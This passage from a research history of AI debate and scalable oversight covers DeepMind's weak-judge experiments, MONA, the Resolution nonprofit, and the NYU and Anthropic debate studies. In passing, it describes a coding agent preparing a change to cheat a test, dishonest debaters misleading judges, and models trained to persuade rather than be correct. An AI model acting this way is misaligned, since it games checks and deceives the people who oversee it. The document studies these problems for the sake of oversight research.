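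### Nine tasks and four judges

In July 2024, seven months after Irving left, DeepMind published the kind of experiment he had been "building up towards" in 2022. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had language models debate each other, with weaker ones as judges. In some tasks, debaters supported their answers with quotations, faced an opponent and argued over several rounds, which were the next steps Irving had named to Filan. However, the researchers took, where possible, their set-up and prompts from a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues outside Irving's group, so the design is poor evidence of his influence.

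Khan and colleagues had worked mainly with one reading task, in which the judge could not see the text. Kenton and colleagues wanted to study judges that lack skill as well as information, since people supervising a superhuman system will lack both. They built nine tasks from existing question sets, sampled 128 questions from each, and reduced every question to one right and one wrong answer.

- **Three tasks with a hidden article.** The debaters read a text that the judge could not see, such as a science fiction story or a Wikipedia article. They quoted passages from it, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not.
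- **Five tasks with nothing hidden.** These covered school mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and very difficult science questions. The judge saw everything the debaters saw.
- **One task with pictures**, on college-level subjects, also with nothing hidden.

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of DeepMind's strongest models, debated for three rounds, arguing for opposite answers in up to 150 words a turn. Each could reason privately before writing its argument. The judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

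Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In the first, the judge answered alone. On the article tasks, they also tested a judge that could read the article, to see how well a judge did with all the information. In the second alternative, consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. They had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a bad case of RLHF in which the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and the system simply learns to persuade.

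### Where debate gave no advantage

Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. This is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can easily do more harm than good. Debate did much less well when compared with a judge answering alone, which is the more important comparison.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
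|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. A value of 0.037 would usually count as significant by itself, but it is one of four comparisons in its column, one for each judge, and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. On the picture task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

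On the hidden-article tasks, debate helped because the debaters could pass on facts that the judge lacked. But every judge did better by reading the article than by judging a debate. If the theory of debate held for these models, a judge with two strong debaters would do about as well as one who had read the article.

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the two middle judges. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. Gemma's result fits that suggestion, but one model is little evidence for a threshold.

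The researchers then varied the set-up. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although debate is supposed to become more powerful with more turns. Neither letting debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts nor giving judges worked examples helped the judges. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

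### When the AI system picks its own side

In real use nobody would tell a system which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the picture questions.

Judges who heard only a consultant believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges who heard a debate were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats for the strongest judge on tasks with nothing hidden, and was higher with consultancy on the hidden-article tasks.

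Judges with similar accuracy can still produce very different training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84 times, as is a judge who accepts 77 of the right answers and rejects 7 of the 16 wrong ones. Training on the first judge's verdicts would reward all 16 mistakes. Training on the second judge's would penalise seven of them, but also seven right answers. This difference was the study's best argument for debate over consultancy, because a system that is usually right most needs a supervisor who can catch its mistakes.

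Kenton and colleagues also asked whether better debaters lead to better verdicts. They had four models, one of them in two versions, argue against each other in one-round debates, and rated them on an Elo scale like the one for chess players. If debater A has rating E_A and debater B has E_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/500)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. Each debater earned a higher rating when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Stronger debaters also led to more accurate judges, but the effect was small, and on text tasks with nothing hidden the debaters hardly differed. Debate has to do better than this eventually, since the point of the method is that supervision should improve as the systems do.

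### Who made the mistakes

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from the logic task, which gives a list of invented facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks what follows from them. In eleven of these, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to take this into account.

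The twelve mistakes on questions about common misconceptions were more varied. In six, the dishonest debater interpreted an ambiguous question in a way that suited the wrong answer, much as human debaters at OpenAI had exploited the word "weight". In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. In one, the judge made another logical error, and in the last, nobody could have settled the question without outside information.

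Shah and his co-authors gave the same explanation in their recap a month later, writing that the arguments seemed quite good but the models were poor judges. They planned to train the judges to be better stand-ins for people, and then to train the debaters. The transcripts support this explanation, though they cover only 24 debates from two tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging debates was also unfamiliar to models that had mostly learned to answer questions directly.

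The study leaves the main claim for debate untested. Debate is meant as a way to train systems, but the 2024 debaters were only prompted to debate. They had also been through RLHF that rewarded honesty, which may have made them lie half-heartedly. The study used no human judges. It also provided little evidence about obfuscated arguments, since a model that has never trained to win debates has had no chance to discover them.

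In the February 2025 hiring post, Shah set a more demanding target for the end of that year. The team hoped to show that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic and difficult task, though the feedback could come from an artificially weakened source. This was one of six goals, and he guessed the team would achieve four or five of them.

According to the post, researchers on the team choose their own projects if they can persuade Shah that the work could plausibly make AI safer and can find enough collaborators. He guessed that his views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the figure completely made up. He preferred many modest, well-executed projects to attempts at a breakthrough, and counted debate among the modest ones.

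### What amplified oversight covers

Shah, Irpan and colleagues published the team's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. It treated amplified oversight as part of the first line of defence against misalignment, meaning an AI system that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Amplified oversight was meant only to prevent a system from exploiting flaws in how its developers score it, as OpenAI's 2019 summariser did when it learned to copy. Other methods would have to deal with a system that pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations.

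Their standard for success is that a person's feedback on an answer should be as good as if the person understood all the system's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to reflect. Their example is a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

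Shah, Irpan and colleagues presented the methods as solutions to a series of problems. RLHF works while raters can judge a system's output. When they no longer can, a model can write critiques to help them. Raters may then be unable to tell whether a critique is sound, so another model criticises it, and repeating this process leads to debate.

The chain draws on both research programmes. Reward models trained on human comparisons go back to the joint work of 2017, and using trained assistants to help a rater is the central idea of recursive reward modelling. The evidence for critiques comes from OpenAI studies by Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues. McAleese's team had called critique a first step of recursive reward modelling, whereas DeepMind's researchers treated it as a step towards debate. They described recursive reward modelling in a few sentences, next to iterated amplification,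 and said the hard part is choosing simpler problems on which to train the helpers. Two of the 2018 paper's authors, Legg and Tom Everitt, were also authors in 2025, so DeepMind had not forgotten Leike's proposal.

Debate contributed far more. Irving and his co-authors supplied the game and the complexity theory behind it. Barnes and Christiano raised the main objection, the problem of obfuscated arguments, and introduced cross-examination to fix a lesser problem. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long for any judge to read.

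Other parts of the plan came from elsewhere. Shah, Irpan and colleagues drew on research into how people work with computers, which has found that people given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the machine. They also discussed raters' biases, such as a liking for long answers, and suggested that developers might model and correct for them. Another problem is that a system may have good reasons it cannot put into words. Leike had accepted a similar limit for drug design.

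The DeepMind researchers planned to concentrate on debate. Its theory lets researchers study some of its weaknesses before superhuman systems exist, and language models can already hold debates. They were more hopeful about improving supervision this way than about learning to control how models generalise from poor supervision, which Leike's team at OpenAI had tried in its weak-to-strong work. They also distanced themselves from the plan Leike and his colleagues published in 2022, treating automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work and not as its main aim. Irving's former group was therefore still closer to his side of the question that had divided him and Amodei in 2018 or 2019.

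Good experiments on debate are still hard to design. Hiding an article from the judge only limits what the judge knows, while a superhuman system would probably also reason and persuade better than its supervisor. Using a weaker model as judge captures some of that gap, but the judge may be too confused to give a useful signal. The task must also be hard enough that ordinary RLHF fails, but easy enough for current models to argue about sensibly.

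### The balance in 2026

By July 2026 the team was working more on Gemini, Google's family of models. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid working on the alignment of current models because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team changed its mind because today's models are probably similar to the ones that will soon speed up AI research. It also works a good deal on monitoring and containing models that might be misaligned.

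The team continued to work on amplified oversight, mostly through experiments with different forms of debate. Shah and Farquhar said that these experiments were still unpublished, so their recap does not show whether the team had reached its goal for 2025. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind paper on AI feedback, does move from prompting debaters to training them. The main theoretical result was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving developed with others.

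The team had also studied people who check facts in AI-written answers. Showing them evidence an AI system had found helped a lot, but adding the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. This complicates the case for critiques and debates, because both give a person more machine-written argument to read.

Another project under the same heading, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to make poor supervision less dangerous. Suppose a coding agent makes a harmless-looking change in its first step that lets it cheat a test in its tenth. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step because the final result scores well. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on whether an overseer approves of it, based partly on the benefits the overseer expects later. The agent gains nothing from preparing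 a trick, even one the overseer would never have noticed. It also loses any incentive to follow good plans whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee. This resembles Leike's proposal to reward an automated researcher one suggestion at a time.

Farquhar and Shah (2026) published a job advertisement, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, as a companion to the recap. They wrote that, compared with their impression of the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, their team stands out for research aimed at systems much more capable than today's, and gave debate, MONA and one of their tests for scheming models as examples. They were recruiting when they made this comparison, and Leike's team at Anthropic also lists scalable oversight among its topics. Their description is more credible because they also admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones.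 They added that this research is not usually about superintelligence, and typically targets a system of roughly human intelligence that greatly speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster.

They expected the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. They would keep investing in amplified oversight because alignment was the only approach they knew of that might work for very powerful systems. Shah had explained the shift to Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, in December 2025, saying that the team mostly knew what it needed to do and that the difficulty was getting it into Gemini. A single model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others. Debate would presumably be among the harder changes, since it involves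 training models over several turns against an opponent, with a judge who has to follow the argument.

The merged team now does both jobs that DeepMind had split between Irving's and Shah's teams in 2022. The method it most wants to prove is the one Irving brought from OpenAI.

### Ties with the institute

Irving kept collaborating with DeepMind after he left. The DeepMind team and the institute have worked together on debate theory and on the practical problems of monitoring AI systems in use. The debate work may have continued simply because Brown-Cohen and Irving were already working together before Irving left. It also suits outside collaboration, because a mathematical proof needs neither a large computer nor a secret model. Shah wrote in 2025 that his team should favour research that DeepMind will eventually use in its models or that needs a frontier company's resources, and that he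 was more likely to recommend outside collaboration for other important work.

The relationship has since become more formal. On 11 December 2025 DeepMind announced a new memorandum of understanding with the institute on foundational safety and security research (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The same day, the government published a broader agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025), which covers scientific research and preparation for advanced AI as well as security. According to a press release from DSIT, the institute's parent department, the broader memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and contains no financial commitments.

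People also connect the organisations, though it is hard to say how many. Farquhar and Shah wrote that many of the team's alumni now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute, and that some are at DeepMind. The passage is about advising outside researchers, so "alumni" may include people the team mentored as well as former employees. The team had advised on more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years, so it can spread its methods without anyone leaving DeepMind.

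## The 2026 departures from the institute to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving announced in the spring of 2026 that he would leave the UK AI Security Institute. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the job had been his favourite to date, and that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and to keep advising the institute. He later told 80,000 Hours that living in the US was better for his partner, and that the Bay Area and London were the two places where he could do his work.

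He left London for family reasons, but those don't explain why he started an organisation instead of joining one of the several Bay Area AI companies that employ alignment researchers, or why some of his colleagues went with him.

The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and soon became Resolution. Of its seven founders, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI. The theory is a branch of mathematics about how systems learn when many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it. Resolution announced that more researchers from Timaeus and the institute's Alignment Team had also joined. Its main base is in Berkeley, and it aims to have 40 to 80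 full-time staff within two years.

The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Six weeks after their first conversation, Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant of $160 million. Resolution gets $108 million as a base and the rest if its hiring and computing needs justify it. The base is about three times what the institute's Alignment Project had raised from all its funders by February. The money will pay for salaries well above the usual level at nonprofits, the use of AI models, and processors to run small and medium-sized experiments. A small part is for grants to other researchers.

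Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its original target if the early work goes well. Its founders expect a lot of new money for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. Relying on that money could be awkward for an organisation that wants to be free to criticise both companies, though a company has less control over a group funded by its shareholders than over its own employees.

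### Several bets, none of them safe

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that the good behaviour developers see in tests will continue in situations they cannot test. They describe the companies' methods as mostly reactive, meaning that the methods work but give little insight into when they will fail.

Irving described three ways to learn about a system that does not exist yet. The companies mainly study the strongest models they can build, but these have not reached the change he expects at superhuman ability. Researchers can also try to reproduce, in a small experiment, a problem they think will appear later. Or they can model the future system mathematically and work out what would happen to it. Resolution plans to concentrate on the last two.

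| Research area | What it would study |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI |
| Learning theory | What a neural network picks up during training, and when |
| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how likely its rare failures are |
| Game theory | How to design incentives, and how AI agents reason about themselves and each other |
| Personas | Traits that a model acquires or loses together |

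Each area will have a research director who reports to Irving and has a lot of freedom over hiring and research. The list of areas is open, and Irving later added philosophy to it.

The founders do not think any one of these bets is highly likely to succeed, and say that all of them could fail. If there were six independent bets, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 47%. The bets are probably not independent, because all the theoretical work could fail for the same reason, for example if results about simplified systems mostly don't apply to real neural networks. But the founders expect partial successes to fill each other's gaps, which would improve the odds.

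The proof for prover-estimator debate showed that a good enough estimator exists but gave no usable way to train one. Resolution's founders accept that debate is useless if practical training never reaches its safe outcomes. They hope that learning theory and game theory can identify which outcomes training will reach.

Oversight could in turn help learning theory. Timaeus's methods may reveal when in training a model forms lasting habits, but not which habits it should form. Suppose a developer can run careful, human-checked debates on only 1% of the training data. It would make sense to run them while the habits are forming, if anyone knew when that was.

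Combining areas in one organisation is also meant to save time. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months get six exchanges in three years, and Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, though he told 80,000 Hours that it might take ten.

The work on personas starts from the observation that human traits come in bundles. For example, someone's opinion on one political issue predicts their opinions on others. A language model learns these bundles from human writing. In the best-known experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the security flaws, and it began to express admiration for dictators. OpenAI has found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Irving also described work at the institute by David Africa, who found that training a model to be consistent could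 make its written reasoning harder to follow. In a separate experiment, lighter training that only matched the overall statistics of the model's behaviour avoided the problem.

This research relies on generalisation, which Irving has distrusted since his disagreement with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. He said he had thought less about such bundles in those years, but that they are now his main source of hope. When Reed asked which technique would work, Irving named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. The 2018 debate paper had already said other methods would be necessary, but Irving now has a much more definite idea of what they are.

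### From recruiting experts to buying tokens

At the institute, Irving's team had tried to break alignment into well-defined problems and pay outside experts to solve them. Resolution will also hire strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, but it plans to give much of the routine work to AI systems. Irving called this a pivot from building up the field towards using machines.

The founders think theory is a good subject for automation because people or software can check a proof, and they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also want to test theoretical results with experiments, which would give them two chances to catch a false result. Suppose AI systems produce 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound. If attempts at a proof remove 90% of the bad ideas, 9 bad ones remain alongside the 10 good ones. If experiments then remove 90% of those 9, about one bad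 idea remains. This calculation optimistically assumes that neither filter rejects good ideas and that their errors are unrelated.

In June 2026 the founders cited better coding agents and a recent AI result, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as signs that automated research had become feasible. But they warned that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Debate theory had this difficulty when its first definition of stability turned out not to support the main theorem. A proof checker could have caught that error, but it cannot check whether the corrected definition describes the arguments that people and AI systems actually make.

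Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which he discussed with 80,000 Hours. He argued that AI systems can improve capabilities by trial and error more easily than they can improve alignment, because a developer who builds a weak model can notice and try again, but one who makes a mistake with the alignment of a superintelligent model may not get another attempt. In his hypothetical example, both kinds of work fail 20% of the time, which gives a 49% chance of at least one alignment failure over three generations of models.

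This objection also applies to the plan that Jan Leike's team had at OpenAI, in which each generation of AI researchers would align the next, and Resolution's plan is similar enough to face it too. Resolution's founders admit they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not secretly working against them. LLMs make mistakes, and mistakes of research judgement are the hardest to notice.

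### The case for staying outside the companies

Joining an AI company would have given the founders access to the strongest models, good security, and a clear view of how the company trains its systems. They said they decided against it because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find mostly obstacles to alignment. They also think safety research in the companies has settled on too few ideas, and that someone who joins with a different idea will find it hard to resist more urgent work.

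Irving later said he had put the first reason badly, because the announcement made it sound as though Resolution would keep quiet until it had to "yell". He now wants it to publish obstacles all the time and celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their most famous results show that whole families of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP.

His own message would be hard to deliver from inside a company. Asked when AI developers should slow down, he said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. One reason is that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He thought a temporary pause would let developers use methods two to ten times slower, which they are unlikely to choose while racing each other.

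Jack Clark welcomed the launch and wrote that independence would let such an organisation raise the alarm if it thought the leading laboratories were doing something dangerous. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has little to gain from saying this. Reed was more doubtful and suggested that persona experiments might be easier in a company, since the results may depend on how much training a model gets after its initial phase. Irving replied that some of the most useful papers had used small open models, and that the area suits mathematical modelling. We can't infer from either point whether results from small models will hold in the largest ones.

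### Do the companies neglect theory?

In the launch announcement, the founders said that most of the companies' safety bets are purely empirical. Irving went further, telling 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. He blamed this on decades of experience in machine learning, which has rewarded people who ran experiments. In his view, the companies used to dismiss theory and now say they want it, but still don't do it.

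If Irving meant that no company does theoretical work on alignment, DeepMind is a counterexample. Its researchers have published theory in Irving's field, including Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who worked there on both doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate.

However, Irving co-wrote both papers, so they are weak evidence that DeepMind would have produced them without him. Only two other people from DeepMind worked on them, and its safety team is much larger. Irving's statement looks right as a claim about proportions. The companies may also have unpublished theoretical work, which outsiders cannot count.

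This does not necessarily amount to neglect. When OpenAI funded the Alignment Project, it argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs their models and computing power. Theory needs neither, so it may be sensible for companies to leave much of it to others. But companies then have to use the results, and the founders admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their largest models. Irving also has an interest in the claim of neglect, since he is trying to hire theorists.

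### What debate still lacks

Irving still considers scalable oversight one of his best hopes, but he told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove the methods in use would work at scale, even in a simplified setting. Prover-estimator debate comes closest, but only under strong assumptions. He said the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw in a long false argument, still has no good solution.

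In practice, models also lose accuracy after a few turns of argument. Irving concludes that current experiments are too far from the case that matters, because a superintelligent system would surely be able to keep an argument going. The loss of accuracy may help explain why cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in DeepMind's 2024 study. A developer could therefore see good results from short debates and learn little about long ones.

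In a forum comment, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more debate experiments with people, and for datasets designed to elicit such arguments.

He also explained why the theory requires Alice to know the answers to the smaller claims. Without this condition, stability would be too easy to achieve. Complexity theorists know how to rewrite a problem as a polynomial, a formula in which a single error in the original affects a large share of the values. In the earlier example of whether 10,403 is prime, the one pair of divisors that refutes the claim would then affect almost all of the values, so there would be plenty of independent evidence. But to calculate even one value, Alice would have to combine the results for every possible divisor, which she could not do for a 600-digit number.

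Irving told 80,000 Hours two political stories that illustrate the intuition behind debate. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, and he won one by waiting until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. Robert Moses, a New York official, drafted state bills with clauses that gave him new powers, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving argued that an equally skilled rival would have exposed the trick and made it useless.

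Both tricks were simple to explain once someone had spotted them. An obfuscated argument is more like a 10,000-page bill that a rival is sure contains a bad clause, although neither the rival nor its drafter can find it. Adding a rival does not solve that problem, and legislators who rejected every bill a rival was suspicious of would never pass a good one.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, at the alignment conference ILIAD III, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superintelligence would probably end in human extinction. gustaf (2026) published an edited text of the discussion in *Transcript* that November.

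Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution's plan for having an effect, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

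Yudkowsky's opening claim challenges scalable oversight even if the method is technically sound. Someone could prove that a form of debate works, and it could still fail because competing companies refuse to pay for it, train it badly, or stop using it when it slows them down. Irving also takes this danger seriously, which is why he wants a slowdown. But he thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, would be enough to bring one about.

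They may also differ on how exact a solution has to be. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody will be able to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely before it is too late, and that if such precision is necessary, "we're not going to make it". He hopes it isn't, because a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour might help correct its own training and so move closer still, while one that starts further away might drift towards something worse. Scalable oversight would help supply the corrections. He doesn't know whether training behaves like this, and finding out is one of Resolution's aims.

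### The institute after the departures

The institute lost three of its senior alignment researchers and several of their colleagues within a few months. They will be hard to replace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. Resolution's founders recognised that there are too few experienced researchers to lead new teams, and that recruiting them may worsen the shortage for everyone else. The founders don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so they will do little to increase the supply of experienced researchers.

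It is unclear who leads the Alignment Team now, or how much research on oversight it has done since June. The Alignment Project had closed to new applications by August, although its existing grants could continue. Money is probably not the main difficulty, since the government promised the institute more in October. The departures matter less for the teams that test models, try to break their safeguards and study AI control, because most of their work did not depend on the people who left.

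Irving still thinks the institute can do things that Resolution cannot. It works closely with the national security services, which matters for judging risks such as biological weapons, and it advises ministers directly. Other governments also listen to it more than to nonprofits, and their officials took work by METR or Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, more seriously when institute staff presented it alongside their own research. If Resolution finds that alignment is harder than the companies assume, the institute may be its best route to the governments that could act on the finding.

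## Debate research at New York University and Anthropic, where Irving never worked

OpenAI, DeepMind, the institute and Resolution all took up debate while Geoffrey Irving worked there, so their work can't show whether the research depended on him. New York University (NYU) and Anthropic are a better test, because both ran large debate experiments without ever employing him.

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher with posts at both New York University and Anthropic, led much of this work. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called the work a "fork" of older ideas, above all those in the 2018 debate paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. He also credited later work by Irving, Amanda Askell and Beth Barnes.

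### A story the judge could not read

Researchers can only test debate with debaters who know more than the judge, and in 2023 nobody had a superhuman AI system to use. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues instead let two debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge could not see. The judge was given a hard comprehension question with one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and each debater defended one of them. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%.

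Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the website highlighted as genuine. This gave the judge some facts to rely on, though the debaters could never show more than a small part of the story. The design meets most of the conditions that Irving and Askell had set for a good test in 2019, and Michael and colleagues cited their essay. The design was also a response to a 2022 experiment in which Alicia Parrish, Bowman and others tried debates of one or two turns in front of judges who could skim the story for 90 seconds. Those debates did not significantly improve the verdicts. Michael and colleagues suspected that the judges had trusted their own skimming and paid little attention to the debaters.

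The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who put 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scored −0.25, while one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.42.

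Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, the single-expert alternative that DeepMind later also used. The researchers estimated that accuracy could not go much above 92.5% because some of the questions were flawed. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Under the rule used to score judges, debates between people averaged −0.89 and the other set-ups about −1.2. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by that measure only debates between people were worth the time.

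Debate gave no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 took the experts' place. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. The comparison of GPT-4 with students fits this conclusion, but it covers only two levels of skill, and GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from those of people.

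The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but a debater who has read a whole short story knows where to look for a flaw, while debaters working on the hard physics problems at OpenAI did not.

### Better persuaders and better verdicts

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same collection of stories and hid them for the same reason, but all their debaters were language models. Akbir Khan was at University College London, and four co-authors, including Bowman, were at Anthropic. Two models argued for three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified or not. Some judges were models and others were people, of whom 21 remained after training and a test.

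| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Model judges who could read the story scored 92.5%. To see how much of the shortfall a method makes up, Khan and colleagues calculated

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help).

For debate this is about 60%. The same sum for consultancy gives about 13%.

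The most important result was that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, although the inventors of debate had seen persuasion as a danger of their method. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, by having a model write up to 32 drafts of each argument and another model, which had not seen the story, pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate because this selection helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

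Some of the benefit came from evidence alone. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, and rose when they left only quotations. They warned that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Hiding a text therefore makes the experiment possible but also favours debate, because the debaters can supply what the judge lacks. DeepMind found no consistent gain when it hid nothing.

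Irving had told Filan that debates need questions from the judge. In this test, human judges did no better when they could ask questions. Perhaps this matters more when the argument is harder to follow than the plot of a short story.

Another limit Bowman saw was that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters will end up quoting all of it. His group therefore helped to build GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Scientists from other fields usually get these questions wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour.

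### What the fork left out

In the 2018 game, each turn narrows the dispute until the judge only has to settle one small claim. Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic dropped that structure. Their judge reads the whole conversation and may leave the question undecided if neither side makes a complete case. That option is meant to make obfuscated arguments less effective, because the judge no longer has to reward a long argument they cannot follow.

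Bowman's version gives up much of what the complexity theory had promised. He acknowledged that it gets stuck when the simplest case for the right answer is too complex for a person, and that the original proposal was aimed at such questions. He thought there were still theoretical problems to solve before anyone could build the original. NYU and Anthropic adopted the contest between two debaters and the hope that lies are easy to expose, but left the proofs to others.

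### Anthropic before Leike arrived

Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because its co-founder Dario Amodei had worked on debate with Irving and Christiano, as Quanta Magazine noted. Michael and colleagues also trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper whose first author was Amodei. Anthropic's interest in debate shows that the idea could grow without Irving, but another of the idea's inventors ran the company. NYU is a better comparison, though researchers there also thanked Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft.

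Anthropic's work on the subject began before Jan Leike joined. In November 2022 Bowman, Askell and others published a study of whether non-experts can reach expert answers with a model's help. Ansh Radhakrishnan then tried to train debaters and described the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Earlier attempts at the company had failed because the models ignored their opponents' arguments, so Radhakrishnan had two copies of Claude 2 each write one opening statement without seeing the other's. A judge model read both statements and was trained on the right answers, while the debaters were trained to win. Over 50 training steps the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The accuracy of a judge that saw only the question stayed at about 67%.

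Radhakrishnan thanked both Leike, then at OpenAI, and Irving, then at DeepMind, for help and feedback. So both had some influence on Anthropic's research while working elsewhere, through conversations that author lists rarely show.

Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024, as Fortune reported, after Khan and colleagues had published their study. The company expected people already working on oversight to report to him, according to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*. He took over a programme that was at least 18 months old, and Anthropic does not seem to have published another major debate experiment since.

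### Experiments after 2024

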